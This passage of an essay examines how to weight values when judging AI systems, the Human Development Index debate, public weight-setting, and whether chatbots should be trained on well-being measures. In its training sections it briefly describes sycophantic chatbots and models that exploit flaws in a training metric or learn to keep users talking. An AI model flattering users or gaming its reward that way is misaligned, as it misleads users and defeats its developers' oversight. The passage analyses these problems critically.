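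No one has yet shown that any of these indicators predicts how well a society copes when AI fails or changes suddenly. Experience with pandemics suggests this will be difficult to show. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, and both then suffered heavily from COVID-19. Later research that adjusted for the age of each country's population and for uncounted deaths found that better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths, but researchers established this only after a pandemic and several years of debate.

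Researchers could learn faster from individual offices, because there are many of them and their systems fail fairly often. They could record each office's fallback capacity in a drill, wait for real failures, and check whether the offices that did well in the drill also kept more claimants paid.

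## Can these values be combined into one score?

An evaluator can combine these values into one score by weighting them, but different reasonable weights often favour different systems. Suppose the benefits office has tested three systems and scored each from 0 to 100 on efficiency, autonomy and dignity. Adding resilience would not change the problem. The table combines the scores using three sets of weights, then shows the alternative of setting a minimum score for each value.

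| System | Efficiency | Autonomy | Dignity | Equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | Minimum of 45 on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60.0 | **67.5** | 52.0 | Fails on autonomy |
| B | 70 | 60 | 60 | **63.3** | 65.0 | 62.0 | **Passes** |
| C | 60 | 85 | 30 | 58.3 | 58.8 | **69.0** | Fails on dignity |

Each system comes first under one of the three sets of weights, but only B meets the minimum. If every possible set of weights were equally likely, B would come first 38 per cent of the time, and A and C would each come first a little under a third of the time. ImpactBench's second, third and fourth places also changed when its developers reweighted it.

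### What each rule assumes

In a weighted average, the ratio of two weights is the rate at which one value can be traded for another. With equal weights, a gain of one point in efficiency makes up for the loss of one point in dignity. With the second set of weights, it makes up for the loss of two points, and with the third set, one point of autonomy is worth three points of any other value. These rates are the same at every level, so a fall in dignity from 30 to 20 lowers the combined score by the same amount as a fall from 90 to 80.

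A geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, gives an extra point more weight when the score is low. For system C, an extra point of dignity is worth about two points of efficiency (60 / 30), while for system B it is worth about 1.2 (70 / 60). With a minimum, gains on other measures can't make up for a score below the line, but the minimum doesn't determine how to trade one measure against another above it.

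Weights also mean little until the office decides what 0 and 100 stand for. A common method gives the worst system on each value 0 and the best 100. With equal weights, A then averages 55.6, B 59.3 and C 33.3. Suppose another supplier enters system D, which scores 60, 10 and 10 and is no better than any rival on any value. D stretches the scales for autonomy and dignity, which shrinks B's lead on both. A now beats B by 73.3 to 66.7. Decision analysts call this rank reversal. The office can prevent this kind of reversal by fixing the ends of each scale before it sees the bids.

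In *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011), the economist Martin Ravallion examines how much published indices change when their components are reweighted. If the components rise and fall together, the weights hardly matter, but there is also little reason to combine the components. Publishers often defend an index by showing that it correlates closely with a reweighted version, but a high correlation can hide large changes for individual countries. The World Bank's ranking of countries by ease of doing business had a correlation of 0.98 with one alternative, yet one country seems to have dropped from about 50th to 80th.

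### Can the values be compared at all?

Some philosophers think no set of weights could be correct, because the values are incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but it doesn't seem to, so they are not equally good.

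This small-improvement argument conflicts with weighted scores. With weights of 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375, B and C both score 61.25, and one more point on any measure would put C ahead. A caseworker who finds the choice between B and C hard would probably still find it hard after C gained a point.

Raz also argues that some relationships depend on refusing to compare their value with money. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that someone who sees companionship and money as exchangeable is not capable of that kind of companionship. He does not conclude that companionship is worth more than any sum, since people who choose money aren't being irrational. The idea is close to Kant's view of dignity as a limit on action, though Raz ties it to social conventions. Critics object that incommensurability then depends on which conventions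 a person takes part in.

In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Ruth Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but draws a milder conclusion. She separates options that can't be compared from options that are "on a par", which are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equal. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems the more creative, and their fields are too different for a tie. A series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, could run from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks one small step in quality can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, must be comparable with Mozart.

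Other philosophers deny that there is a gap to explain. Perhaps one career really is better and we know too little to tell which. Or perhaps "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so that some cases are borderline without any special relation between the options. On either view, the office can keep the idea of a best system, but it still has no weights for combining the values.

An economist might answer that the dispute makes no practical difference, because the office has to buy something and its choice reveals a trade-off anyway. If it buys B instead of A, it gives up 20 points of efficiency for 20 of autonomy and 10 of dignity. The office still weighs the values if it refuses to state weights, but claimants then have a harder time challenging how it weighed them.

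That is a strong argument for openness, but a weak argument that a precise exchange rate exists. Buying B is consistent with any of the 38 per cent of possible weightings that put B first, so the choice reveals only a wide range of weightings. Choosing an option also does not show that the chooser thought it better. Under the rule Sen calls maximisation, a choice is justified if no available option is better, so an office that thinks B and C are on a par may buy either.

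The risk of this freedom is that an office could replace B with a slightly worse version of C, then replace that with a slightly worse version of B, and defend each step on the grounds that the two systems were on a par. It would end up with a worse B, having paid twice to move its data. The philosopher John Broome advises treating the first choice as a decision against the inferior alternatives too, and reversing it only after disowning it. For a public office, that means writing down why it chose B.

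### Doing without a single score

The least controversial alternative is Pareto comparison, under which one system beats another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. This eliminates D without weights. It can't rank A, B and C against each other, because each does better than both of the others on at least one value. It also ranks fewer pairs of systems as the list of values grows. If two systems are evenly matched and their results on different values are unrelated, the chance that one does better on every value is 25 per cent with three values and 0.2 per cent with ten.

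A dashboard lets the office see that A's problem is autonomy and C's is dignity, which an average would hide. But the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP concedes that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another gets worse. Some of the people the group consulted also warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default measure. Similarly, a busy office manager with 30 indicators may well look only at the cost per claim.

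Minimum thresholds, which Nussbaum favours for her ten capabilities, prevent a high score on one value from hiding a serious lack of another. In the example, only B passes if the minimum is above 40 and no higher than 60, so the exact figure within that range hardly matters. At 40 or below, A also passes, and above 60 no system does. Thresholds also ignore how far a system falls short. System A fails with 40 for autonomy, just as it would with 5, and if the measurement could be wrong by five points either way, A may not have failed at all. Return on Flourishing combines thresholds with a score, which at least gives the office a way to choose between systems that pass.

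Strict priority ranks systems by the most important value and uses the others only to break ties. The philosopher James Griffin calls the underlying idea "trumping", where even the smallest amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. Putting autonomy first selects C, which scores 60 for efficiency, 85 for autonomy and 30 for dignity. But it would also rank C above a system that scored 100, 84 and 100, and almost nobody would accept that ranking. Griffin's weaker version, in which enough of one value outranks any amount of another, is more plausible, but someone has to decide how much is enough.

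### Thirty-five years of the Human Development Index

The longest public argument about weights is about the Human Development Index (HDI), which the UN Development Programme has published since 1990. The index combines life expectancy, education and income per person, with equal weights. The High-Level Expert Group calls equal weighting transparent but "essentially arbitrary". Statistical methods can derive weights from the data instead, but they often give more weight to indicators that rise and fall together. That makes sense only if the indicators all reflect the same underlying thing, which health and income do not.

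For its first twenty years the HDI was an ordinary average, so a gain in income could fully make up for a loss of health at the same rate whether health was good or terrible. In 2010 its publishers switched to a geometric mean to correct this. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, worked out what the new formula implied about the value of life. If *y* is a country's yearly income per person in dollars and *e* its life expectancy, the extra income that would exactly offset the loss of one year of life expectancy is

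*y* × ln(*y* / 163) / (*e* − 20)

where $163 and 20 years were the lowest values on the index's scales. Qatar's income was about $79,400 and its life expectancy 76, so a year was worth about $8,800. Zimbabwe's income was $176 and its life expectancy 47, so a year was worth about 50 cents (Ravallion's exact figure is $0.51). A policy that cost every Zimbabwean a year of life on average and raised incomes by 52 cents would have counted as human development.

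Rodríguez, in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, defended the formula on behalf of the UN office that publishes the index. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, not welfare, and that once people have food, shelter and clothing, more income adds little to what they can do or be, which is why health looks very valuable relative to income in rich countries. He added that the new formula had barely changed Africa's position, moving its average from 64.1 to 62.3 per cent of the world's.

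Ravallion (2010) replied in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that Rodríguez could not dismiss the trade-offs as irrelevant while defending a change whose whole purpose was to alter them. He proposed another formula that also makes a low score count for more, but places a higher value on life in poor countries. In a journal article, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) added that the index now valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

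Ravallion has the stronger argument. Rodríguez's argument explains why a year of life is worth so many dollars in Qatar, but not why it is worth 50 cents in Zimbabwe. The low figure comes mostly from how income was scaled. Zimbabwe's income was close to the bottom of the scale, so its income score was nearly zero, and in a geometric mean a score near zero makes gains in everything else almost worthless. With the bottom of the scale set at $100, as the UN set it the following year, the same formula gives about $3.70, roughly seven times as much.

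*The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Ravallion's alternative makes more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but ranks countries less sensibly. A formula's ranking can therefore look right even when its trade-offs look wrong, so the benefits office should check both before it adopts a formula.

Despite this criticism, the HDI's three main weights have stayed equal. Ravallion had hoped that an index could start a public debate that would improve its weights, but he saw little sign of this. The High-Level Expert Group discussed a different approach, which starts from household income, lowers it where inequality is high, and lowers it again where health or the environment falls short of a benchmark. The size of each reduction would reflect what people say they would give up. Economists already have such estimates for health, but not for most other dimensions.

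### Who should decide what counts?

Before anyone sets weights, someone has to decide what each value means. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical finding a "mixed claim" if at least one of its variables depends on a value judgement. An example is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". Researchers can test this with data only after deciding whether well-being means good moods, satisfaction with life or functioning well. Their choice limits what they can find. If they measure only mood, for example, they can't find that a tortured artist's life is going well.

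The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought scientists could avoid such judgements by letting others define well-being and only estimating how much of it people have. The office would then report only that, if well-being means satisfaction with life, its chatbot improved claimants' well-being. Alexandrova replies that facts and values are harder to separate in practice, because researchers learn about values from their findings. Psychologists came to regard attachment as essential to children's well-being partly because they had seen what happened to orphans in institutions. This is a good reason to give scientists a say in the definition, but not a reason for reports to leave out the definition they assume. Alexandrova herself wants researchers to state it clearly.

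Alexandrova mainly worries that researchers may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may not notice that they have made a value judgement. For example, a UK Treasury economist once told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Questionnaires can also contain unnoticed value judgements. In *Is Well-being a Number?* on The Brains Blog, Alexandrova complains that psychologists mostly validate well-being scales against similar scales, which turns a philosophical question into a technical one.

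Alexandrova's remedy has three steps. Researchers first state the values behind their measure, then check whether the finding holds under the main rival definitions of well-being. If the office's chatbot improves claimants' moods, life satisfaction and housing, nobody needs to settle which of these is well-being. If the definitions give different answers, the researchers should settle the matter together with scholars of well-being, the officials who will use the results and a representative sample of the people affected. They would hear the case for each option and try to agree, voting if necessary. She admits that this is expensive and may not work.

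Her example from practice is the consultation that Britain's Office for National Statistics held between 2010 and 2012 on how to measure national well-being. The office published its proposed measures and asked whether they gave a complete picture and struck the right balance between people's feelings and objective facts. The final set included both kinds, from happiness to life expectancy. But the office resolved disagreements largely by including as many items as it could, which is easy on a dashboard. A benefits office choosing between B and C can't do this, because it has to give up some autonomy or some dignity.

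### One set of weights for every country?

The Global Flourishing Study suggests that the choice of components can decide which countries appear to do best. The study surveys more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and one territory every year for five years. Tyler VanderWeele describes the latest results in an interview with Laine Perfas, *The things that money can't buy* (2026). People in richer countries tend to rate their lives and finances more highly, while people in middle-income countries tend to report better relationships, more meaning and more concern for others. Indonesia, the Philippines, Israel, Mexico and Poland had the highest overall flourishing, and Japan and Turkey the lowest. Middle-income countries also topped the earlier ranking, according to the Harvard Gazette's *More proof that money isn't everything* (2025).

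An index of life evaluation and financial security would therefore favour richer countries, while an index of relationships and meaning would favour middle-income ones. Within countries, people with more financial security report more meaning in life, but average meaning is lower in richer countries. An AI company that used country averages to predict what would help an individual user could get the direction wrong.

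These comparisons need care because people in different cultures, such as Japan and Mexico, may use a ten-point scale differently. VanderWeele describes his explanations for the ranking, such as close communities and religious attendance, as partly speculation. The newest results suggest that good relationships, hope, gratitude and the freedom to pursue what matters improve people's lives everywhere, but have the largest effect in more developed countries. If so, a universal weight for relationships would be too low in some places or too high in others. Ravallion makes the same point about households, since access to a school matters more to a family with children.

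### Letting the public set the weights

A few projects have let people outside a company or office set the values for an AI system. *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists eight participatory projects, including WeBuildAI and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI.

WeBuildAI came closest to setting weights. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. A program used each person's choices to build a model estimating how much weight that person gave to each factor. For every new donation, each person's model ranked the recipients, and recipients earned points for their place in each ranking. Participants also decided how much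 each group's votes should count, and gave the largest share to the charity's staff. The benefits office could do the same with pairs of imaginary systems, which would probably be easier for claimants than choosing between 0.25 and 0.6.

In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and voted on them, and the organisers kept those with support across the two opinion groups that emerged. About half the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list. A model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's, and was about as capable. But statements that ranked the common good above individual liberty, or the reverse, were left out because they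 didn't win enough support. Selecting for consensus therefore works well for finding shared values but poorly for settling the trade-offs between them.

Voting on trade-offs does not always produce a clear winner. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a voting rule, with the people affected as voters and the system's possible outputs as candidates. The system is therefore subject to the paradoxes of voting. Suppose claimants rank three systems C, A, B, caseworkers rank them B, C, A, and taxpayers rank them A, B, C. If the groups have equal votes, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No system beats both of the others, so whoever sets the order of the pairwise votes can determine which one is chosen.

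Averaging people's weights avoids the cycle but rewards exaggeration. If three groups submit the three sets of weights from the table, the averages are about 0.34, 0.39 and 0.26, and B wins with 63.4 points to C's 62.0. If the group that favours autonomy claims to care only about autonomy, C wins with 67.4 to B's 62.8. Using the median for each weight instead of the average would limit this.

Even when people take part honestly, someone else usually decides how much their answers count. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), ordinary people rated how much they wanted various AI policies. Their ratings were combined with harm reduction and cost into an overall score. The basic version weights these components equally, so the formula determined how much the public's ratings counted. *The urban right to AI* warns that organisations can choose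 the community input they like while keeping control of the agenda, and *AI-Voyager* (2026) notes similar warnings about superficial or extractive participation. The benefits office could reduce this risk by publishing its method before the consultation and afterwards explaining any weight it changed.

AI could make consultation less time-consuming by speaking for people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes three processes that give people different amounts of say. In the first, a person joins a group discussion with AI agents that play representatives of the public, governments and companies. In the second, an AI agent interviews the person and then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents. In the third, a single agent interviews the person and the other representatives, then writes the policy without further input. The third process would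 take the least of a claimant's time, but she couldn't correct the agent if it misunderstood her.

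## Should AI be trained on well-being measures?

A developer can use a well-being measure to test a finished model, or can train the model to score higher on it. Few people object to testing, but training is more controversial because the model will also learn to exploit flaws in the measure. However, training always optimises some score, and for chatbots that score is often a prediction of what raters will like.

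### From testing to training

There are several steps between reporting a well-being measure and training an AI system on it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with people from seven online platforms, lists four ways a platform can use a metric. It can be a goal for the whole company, a team's goal over six to twelve months, a reason to launch or drop a feature after a week or two of testing, or a term in the formula that ranks every post. A benefits office could likewise publish claimants' well-being once a year, judge its digital team by it, refuse to launch a chatbot that lowers it, or train the chatbot on it. Training would influence every reply, rather than the handful of decisions an annual figure would influence.

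Sturgeon and colleagues, who created the test HumanAgencyBench, advise developers not to train models on it. One reason is Goodhart's law, and another is that a benchmark is only a sample. A few hundred test conversations are evidence about millions of real ones only while nobody trains on them, just as twenty exam questions show how well a student knows a course only if nobody has taught her those twenty answers.

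This is good advice about any particular test, but it leaves open what developers should train on instead. If they reserve every measure of well-being for testing, they will still be training AI systems to win raters' approval.

### The case for an optional mode

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that user approval is a reasonable objective for coding or summarising, where users can judge the result at once, but an incomplete one for advice about their lives. They note that people trust mentors and therapists partly for their willingness to say unwelcome things, and therefore want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term well-being.

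In this mode the user would also pick a role for the assistant. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her when it matters. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing her goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it or switch modes. The proposal is a position paper, and nobody has yet trained such a mode and measured the results. Three of its four authors lead a three-year, US$3.6 million project on AI and flourishing, funded by the Templeton Foundation, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing*.

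Their main example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The assistant tells her, "They're probably just busy", and she likes the answer, which may well be true on any one evening. But after several weeks of such answers, she may have put off admitting to herself that the other person isn't interested. No rater who judged a single reply would have marked it down.

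Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) call this alignment myopia, meaning a focus on immediate preferences that neglects later consequences. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* reviews its possible effects on thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. In each area, benefits such as relief, speed or confidence tend to come at once and show up in ratings, while harms such as lost skills or dependence tend to come later and be missed. If so, ratings have a predictable bias towards immediate benefits, which is worse than random noise. Many of the wider social harms in the review have yet to be demonstrated, and Denton and colleagues don't attribute the others to training alone.

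### Three signals for a delayed outcome

Suppose the user exchanges forty messages with the assistant over three weeks and says a month later that she wishes she had seen the truth sooner. The developers have one piece of information about forty replies. They can't tell which replies caused her regret, or whether she would have felt the same without the assistant. The benefits office would have the same credit-assignment problem if it trained its chatbot on evictions. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of signal that could help, at very different costs.

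The easiest measure to collect is a set of markers, based on behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, that an evaluator can score in each reply. In the romance example, an LLM judge could check whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty, invites her to consider the other person's perspective, and comforts her without endorsing her theory. This gives forty scores instead of one, without a month's wait. But someone would first have to show that the markers predict how users fare.

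Another signal, which takes more work to obtain, comes from a second model that predicts how an unfinished conversation will turn out. If the prediction gets worse after a reply, that reply probably did some harm. Developers need conversations with known outcomes to train this model, so they have to follow up with at least some users.

The most expensive method is to compare whole conversations by what users say later, and train the assistant to have the kind that leave people with less regret or more clarity. Developers don't need to know which reply mattered, but they need many follow-up answers. For example, suppose a better way of replying would cut the share of users with regrets from 30 to 27 per cent. If developers paired conversations at random, one from each version, 59 per cent of the pairs would tie, and the better version would win only 54 per cent of the rest. Developers can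 still train a model on such a weak signal, but only with a very large number of pairs.

Regret alone is also a doubtful training target. The user may have no regrets because the other person happened to write back, or because the assistant convinced her that waiting was wise. Anderson and colleagues would therefore combine these signals with separate targets for truthfulness, support and agency, and set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement.

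In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) also look for quick signals. Their co-authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They define positive alignment as developing AI that stays safe and also actively supports flourishing, in ways that users choose. They would pursue it at every stage of training, starting with selecting more text that shows people treating each other well. They suggest that a model drawn towards good behaviour might avoid sycophancy without developers having to fix each fault separately. This suggestion rests on an analogy with positive psychology, and they have no experiment to support it.

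The early signs of flourishing they propose include changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. These are self-reports, which were misleading in the Turkish trial of AI tutors. They also propose a more promising measure, which is whether the assistant helps someone finish a task while building their skill to do it alone. Developers can check this by having the person do the task without the assistant.

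### What reward shaping can and can't do

There is a mathematically safe way to use the predictor. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999 as potential-based reward shaping. If *s* is the conversation before a reply, *s*′ the conversation after it, and Φ(*s*) the predicted outcome, the developer adds this bonus to the reward for the reply:

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ, which is at most 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and the real outcome is the user's rating, a month later, of how clearly she sees her situation, from 0 to 10. The predictor initially predicts a rating of 5.

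| Reply | Prediction before | Prediction after | Real outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They're probably just busy" | 5 | 4 | – | −1 |
| Asks what would make her stop waiting | 4 | 7 | – | +3 |
| Helps her plan an honest question | 7 | 0 (conversation over) | 8 | +1 |

The rewards add up to 3, which is the real outcome of 8 minus the starting prediction of 5, because every later prediction is added once and subtracted once. The assistant can't influence the starting prediction, so the bonuses give it earlier feedback on which replies helped without changing which way of conducting the conversation is best.

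If a developer instead rewarded the assistant with the predicted score after every reply, ten more replies with the prediction stuck at 7 would add 70 points, compared with none under the shaping formula. The assistant would therefore learn to keep her talking.

But as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, shaping helps only with credit assignment and can't determine which outcome is worth pursuing. If the follow-up measures how hopeful the user feels about the relationship instead of how clearly she sees it, shaping will speed up training towards false hope. The cancellation also requires the real outcome at the end. A company that saved money by dropping the follow-up and treating the last prediction as the outcome would train its assistant to get high predictions, much as developers now train assistants to get high scores from a reward model.

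### Four objections

One of four objections that Anderson and colleagues answer is that preference-based training is the right default, because it produces assistants that most people like, whereas a well-being objective could make them intrusive and preachy. They reply that the default would stay as it is, with the well-being mode as an option. This answers the objection but leaves open how many people would switch. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal document from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on a setting that hides how many likes a post has. Only 0.72 per cent of users turned it on themselves, but 35 per cent left it on when Meta turned it on for them. An optional mode might therefore do little for the people who need it most, who may be the least likely to look for a coach. However, 45 per cent of people in one of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies chose a style other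 than the sycophantic one after trying all three, so more people might switch if providers offered everyone a trial.

Another objection is that nobody can measure long-term outcomes well enough, or without prying. The reply is that follow-ups can be voluntary and brief, and that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives and which nobody audits. This reply makes a better case for testing AI systems on well-being measures than for training on them. Testing looks feasible, since Luettgau and colleagues followed up more than 2,000 people after a few weeks, and a large company could do far more. The case for training is weaker partly because the effects may be small. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to social media feeds typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. To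 have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, a company would need about 12,500 people for a single comparison of two versions. Denton and colleagues add that many other things influence users' lives, and that evidence from long studies usually arrives after developers have finished the model. Anderson and colleagues seem to accept part of this, since they would use follow-ups first for evaluation, and for training only once researchers had validated them.

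Another concern is paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. Anderson and colleagues rely on consent to address this. The user chooses the mode, sees the reasons for any disagreement and can leave. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish guidance that a user has authorised, to align her actions with her deeper goals, from goals that somebody else sets for her.

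Consent works well when the user has stated the goal. If she has told the assistant that she wants to stop waiting for people who don't call, it can remind her of that on a bad evening without imposing anything. Consent works less well for the training objective. A user who picks "coach" hasn't chosen low regret after a month over, say, loyalty or hope, and she can't see how the choice of follow-up question has shaped the replies. She may also change her mind. If she chose the coach on Monday and begs for comfort on Friday, the assistant has to decide which wish counts, unless she has a right to overrule it, in which case Friday's wish prevails. Laukkonen and colleagues would let an assistant's memory favour long-term projects over impulsive requests, and write that such systems could act as "curators of the user's flourishing". That is hard to reconcile with their insistence that users define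 flourishing for themselves. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels can steer people even in an optional mode, and want those audited too. Consent reduces paternalism a good deal, but someone other than the user still chooses what the model learns to value.

The last objection is that companies can deal with these problems through product design, such as instructions, reminders and settings, without changing training. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep undermining such features, and that later product changes may weaken them. This is their weakest reply, because the evidence is mixed. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, instructions based on established therapies made no detectable difference to well-being, which supports the reply. But GPT Tutor avoided GPT Base's harm to learning through instructions and prepared solutions, without retraining.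 Design is also quicker to change and easier to undo than training. A provider would be sensible to try design first and turn to training where it fails.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family over videos and articles. The stated reason was well-being, since research had suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to each other. He said that time spent on Facebook would probably fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, describes internal documents about the change.

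Facebook scored posts by the "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, they produced. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Kind and furious comments scored the same, so a quarrel with ten significant comments earned as many points as 300 likes.

The change partly worked as promised. Time spent on Facebook fell, and people found posts from those close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But publishers and political parties soon learned what the formula rewarded. The head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them hostile, while articles on self-care and animals did poorly. One Polish party's social media team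 estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Both had an interest in blaming Facebook, but its own data scientists also wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

Facebook also adopted the new metric because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave. The metric slowed the fall in comments, and the television station KEYT reports that an internal note from November 2019 credited it with quickly helping engagement. By then the metric had become a goal in its own right. In April 2020, staff proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. According to the team leader's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had already made a similar change for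 posts about health and civic issues, and in August 2021 it announced wider tests of a feed that gave less weight to comments and shares on political posts.

Facebook trained its feed on behaviour that earlier research had linked to well-being, not on well-being itself, so both sides can cite the case. The link weakened once the behaviour became the target. The markers that Anderson and colleagues would score on each reply are also behaviours that earlier research linked to well-being, so they could fail in the same way. A chatbot might learn to ask about the other person's perspective in every reply because the judge gives points for it.

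Facebook did measure well-being separately. In 2018 it surveyed 100,000 people and compared those with the new ranking to a group that had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report no difference in general well-being. The change had neither delivered its stated benefit nor measurably harmed the average user, although such a comparison can't detect a change in what parties and publishers post to everyone. Facebook's other surveys that summer found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. The measures it kept for testing revealed these problems, but managers gave more weight to the metric they had set as a target.

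### Ranking by what people say

Platforms can also ask people about individual posts, as five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already did. They show a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" to a random sample of users, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and include the predictions in the ranking. On one platform the typical correlation between predicted and real answers was about 0.2, so the predictions explained only about 4 per cent of the variation. Participants also said that users rate almost everything 4 or 5 out of 5, which is why YouTube once offered answers from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

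Even crude predictions can help with specific problems. When Facebook added the "worth your time" prediction to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets by users' stated wishes left attacks on the other political side about as common as before. A variant that favoured the less hostile tweet when people liked tweets equally greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

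Ranking for quality can also benefit a company commercially in the long run. Facebook removed many of the quality terms from some users' rankings. After a month those users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Judging the change after a month would therefore have led to the wrong commercial decision. The evidence in the workshop paper is uneven, since much of it comes from leaked documents or the recollections of people who work for platforms.

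The largest independent experiment surveyed people on outcomes that its social media rankings did not directly optimise. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. Participants kept their normal feeds or got one of five alternatives. One moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

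Across the five alternatives, hostility between supporters of different parties fell by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which is about as much as it grew, on average, every two and a half years in recent decades. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the alternatives had no effect on well-being. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the usual feeds on their phones. A platform that changed everyone's feed might see larger effects.

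*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes feeds that are also personalised, weighted by each user's answers to a survey of their values. In the experiment, 141 people tried to tell such a feed from Twitter's own. This tested whether people notice the difference but did not measure whether the feed makes them better off.

These experiments support training on narrow targets such as reducing misinformation or hostility. General well-being hardly changed in any of them, perhaps because one feed is a small part of anyone's life. A chatbot that someone consults every day about her marriage could affect it more. But a measure that barely responds to what the system does is a poor training objective, whatever its merits as a goal.

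### What companies say they optimise for

In August 2025, three months after withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. It says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but didn't say what those measures were. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and announced that when people asked questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT would help them think the question through instead of answering it. Such help is close to what Anderson and colleagues' coach offers, except that OpenAI planned it for everyone, without users having to ask for it.

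In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This is a measure of retention, which Denton and colleagues warn about. Social media companies moved from counting clicks to pursuing "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether users stayed, which can't distinguish a helpful product from an addictive one. Cheng and colleagues' participants, for example, were more willing to return to the chatbot that took their side.

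Advertising adds to the pressure. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put ads in ChatGPT, it said that the ads would not influence answers and that subscriptions remained its long-term priority (Fortune, 2026). It also promised not to optimise for the time users spend in ChatGPT. A column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that this promise would be harder to keep than the others.

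Anthropic instead makes well-being part of the training objective as a written principle, not a measured result. Its constitution, a document it uses in training its Claude models, includes the principle that they should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Denton and colleagues point out that training on principles still mostly involves judging single replies, so it has the same difficulty with the user who asks for reassurance every night for three weeks.

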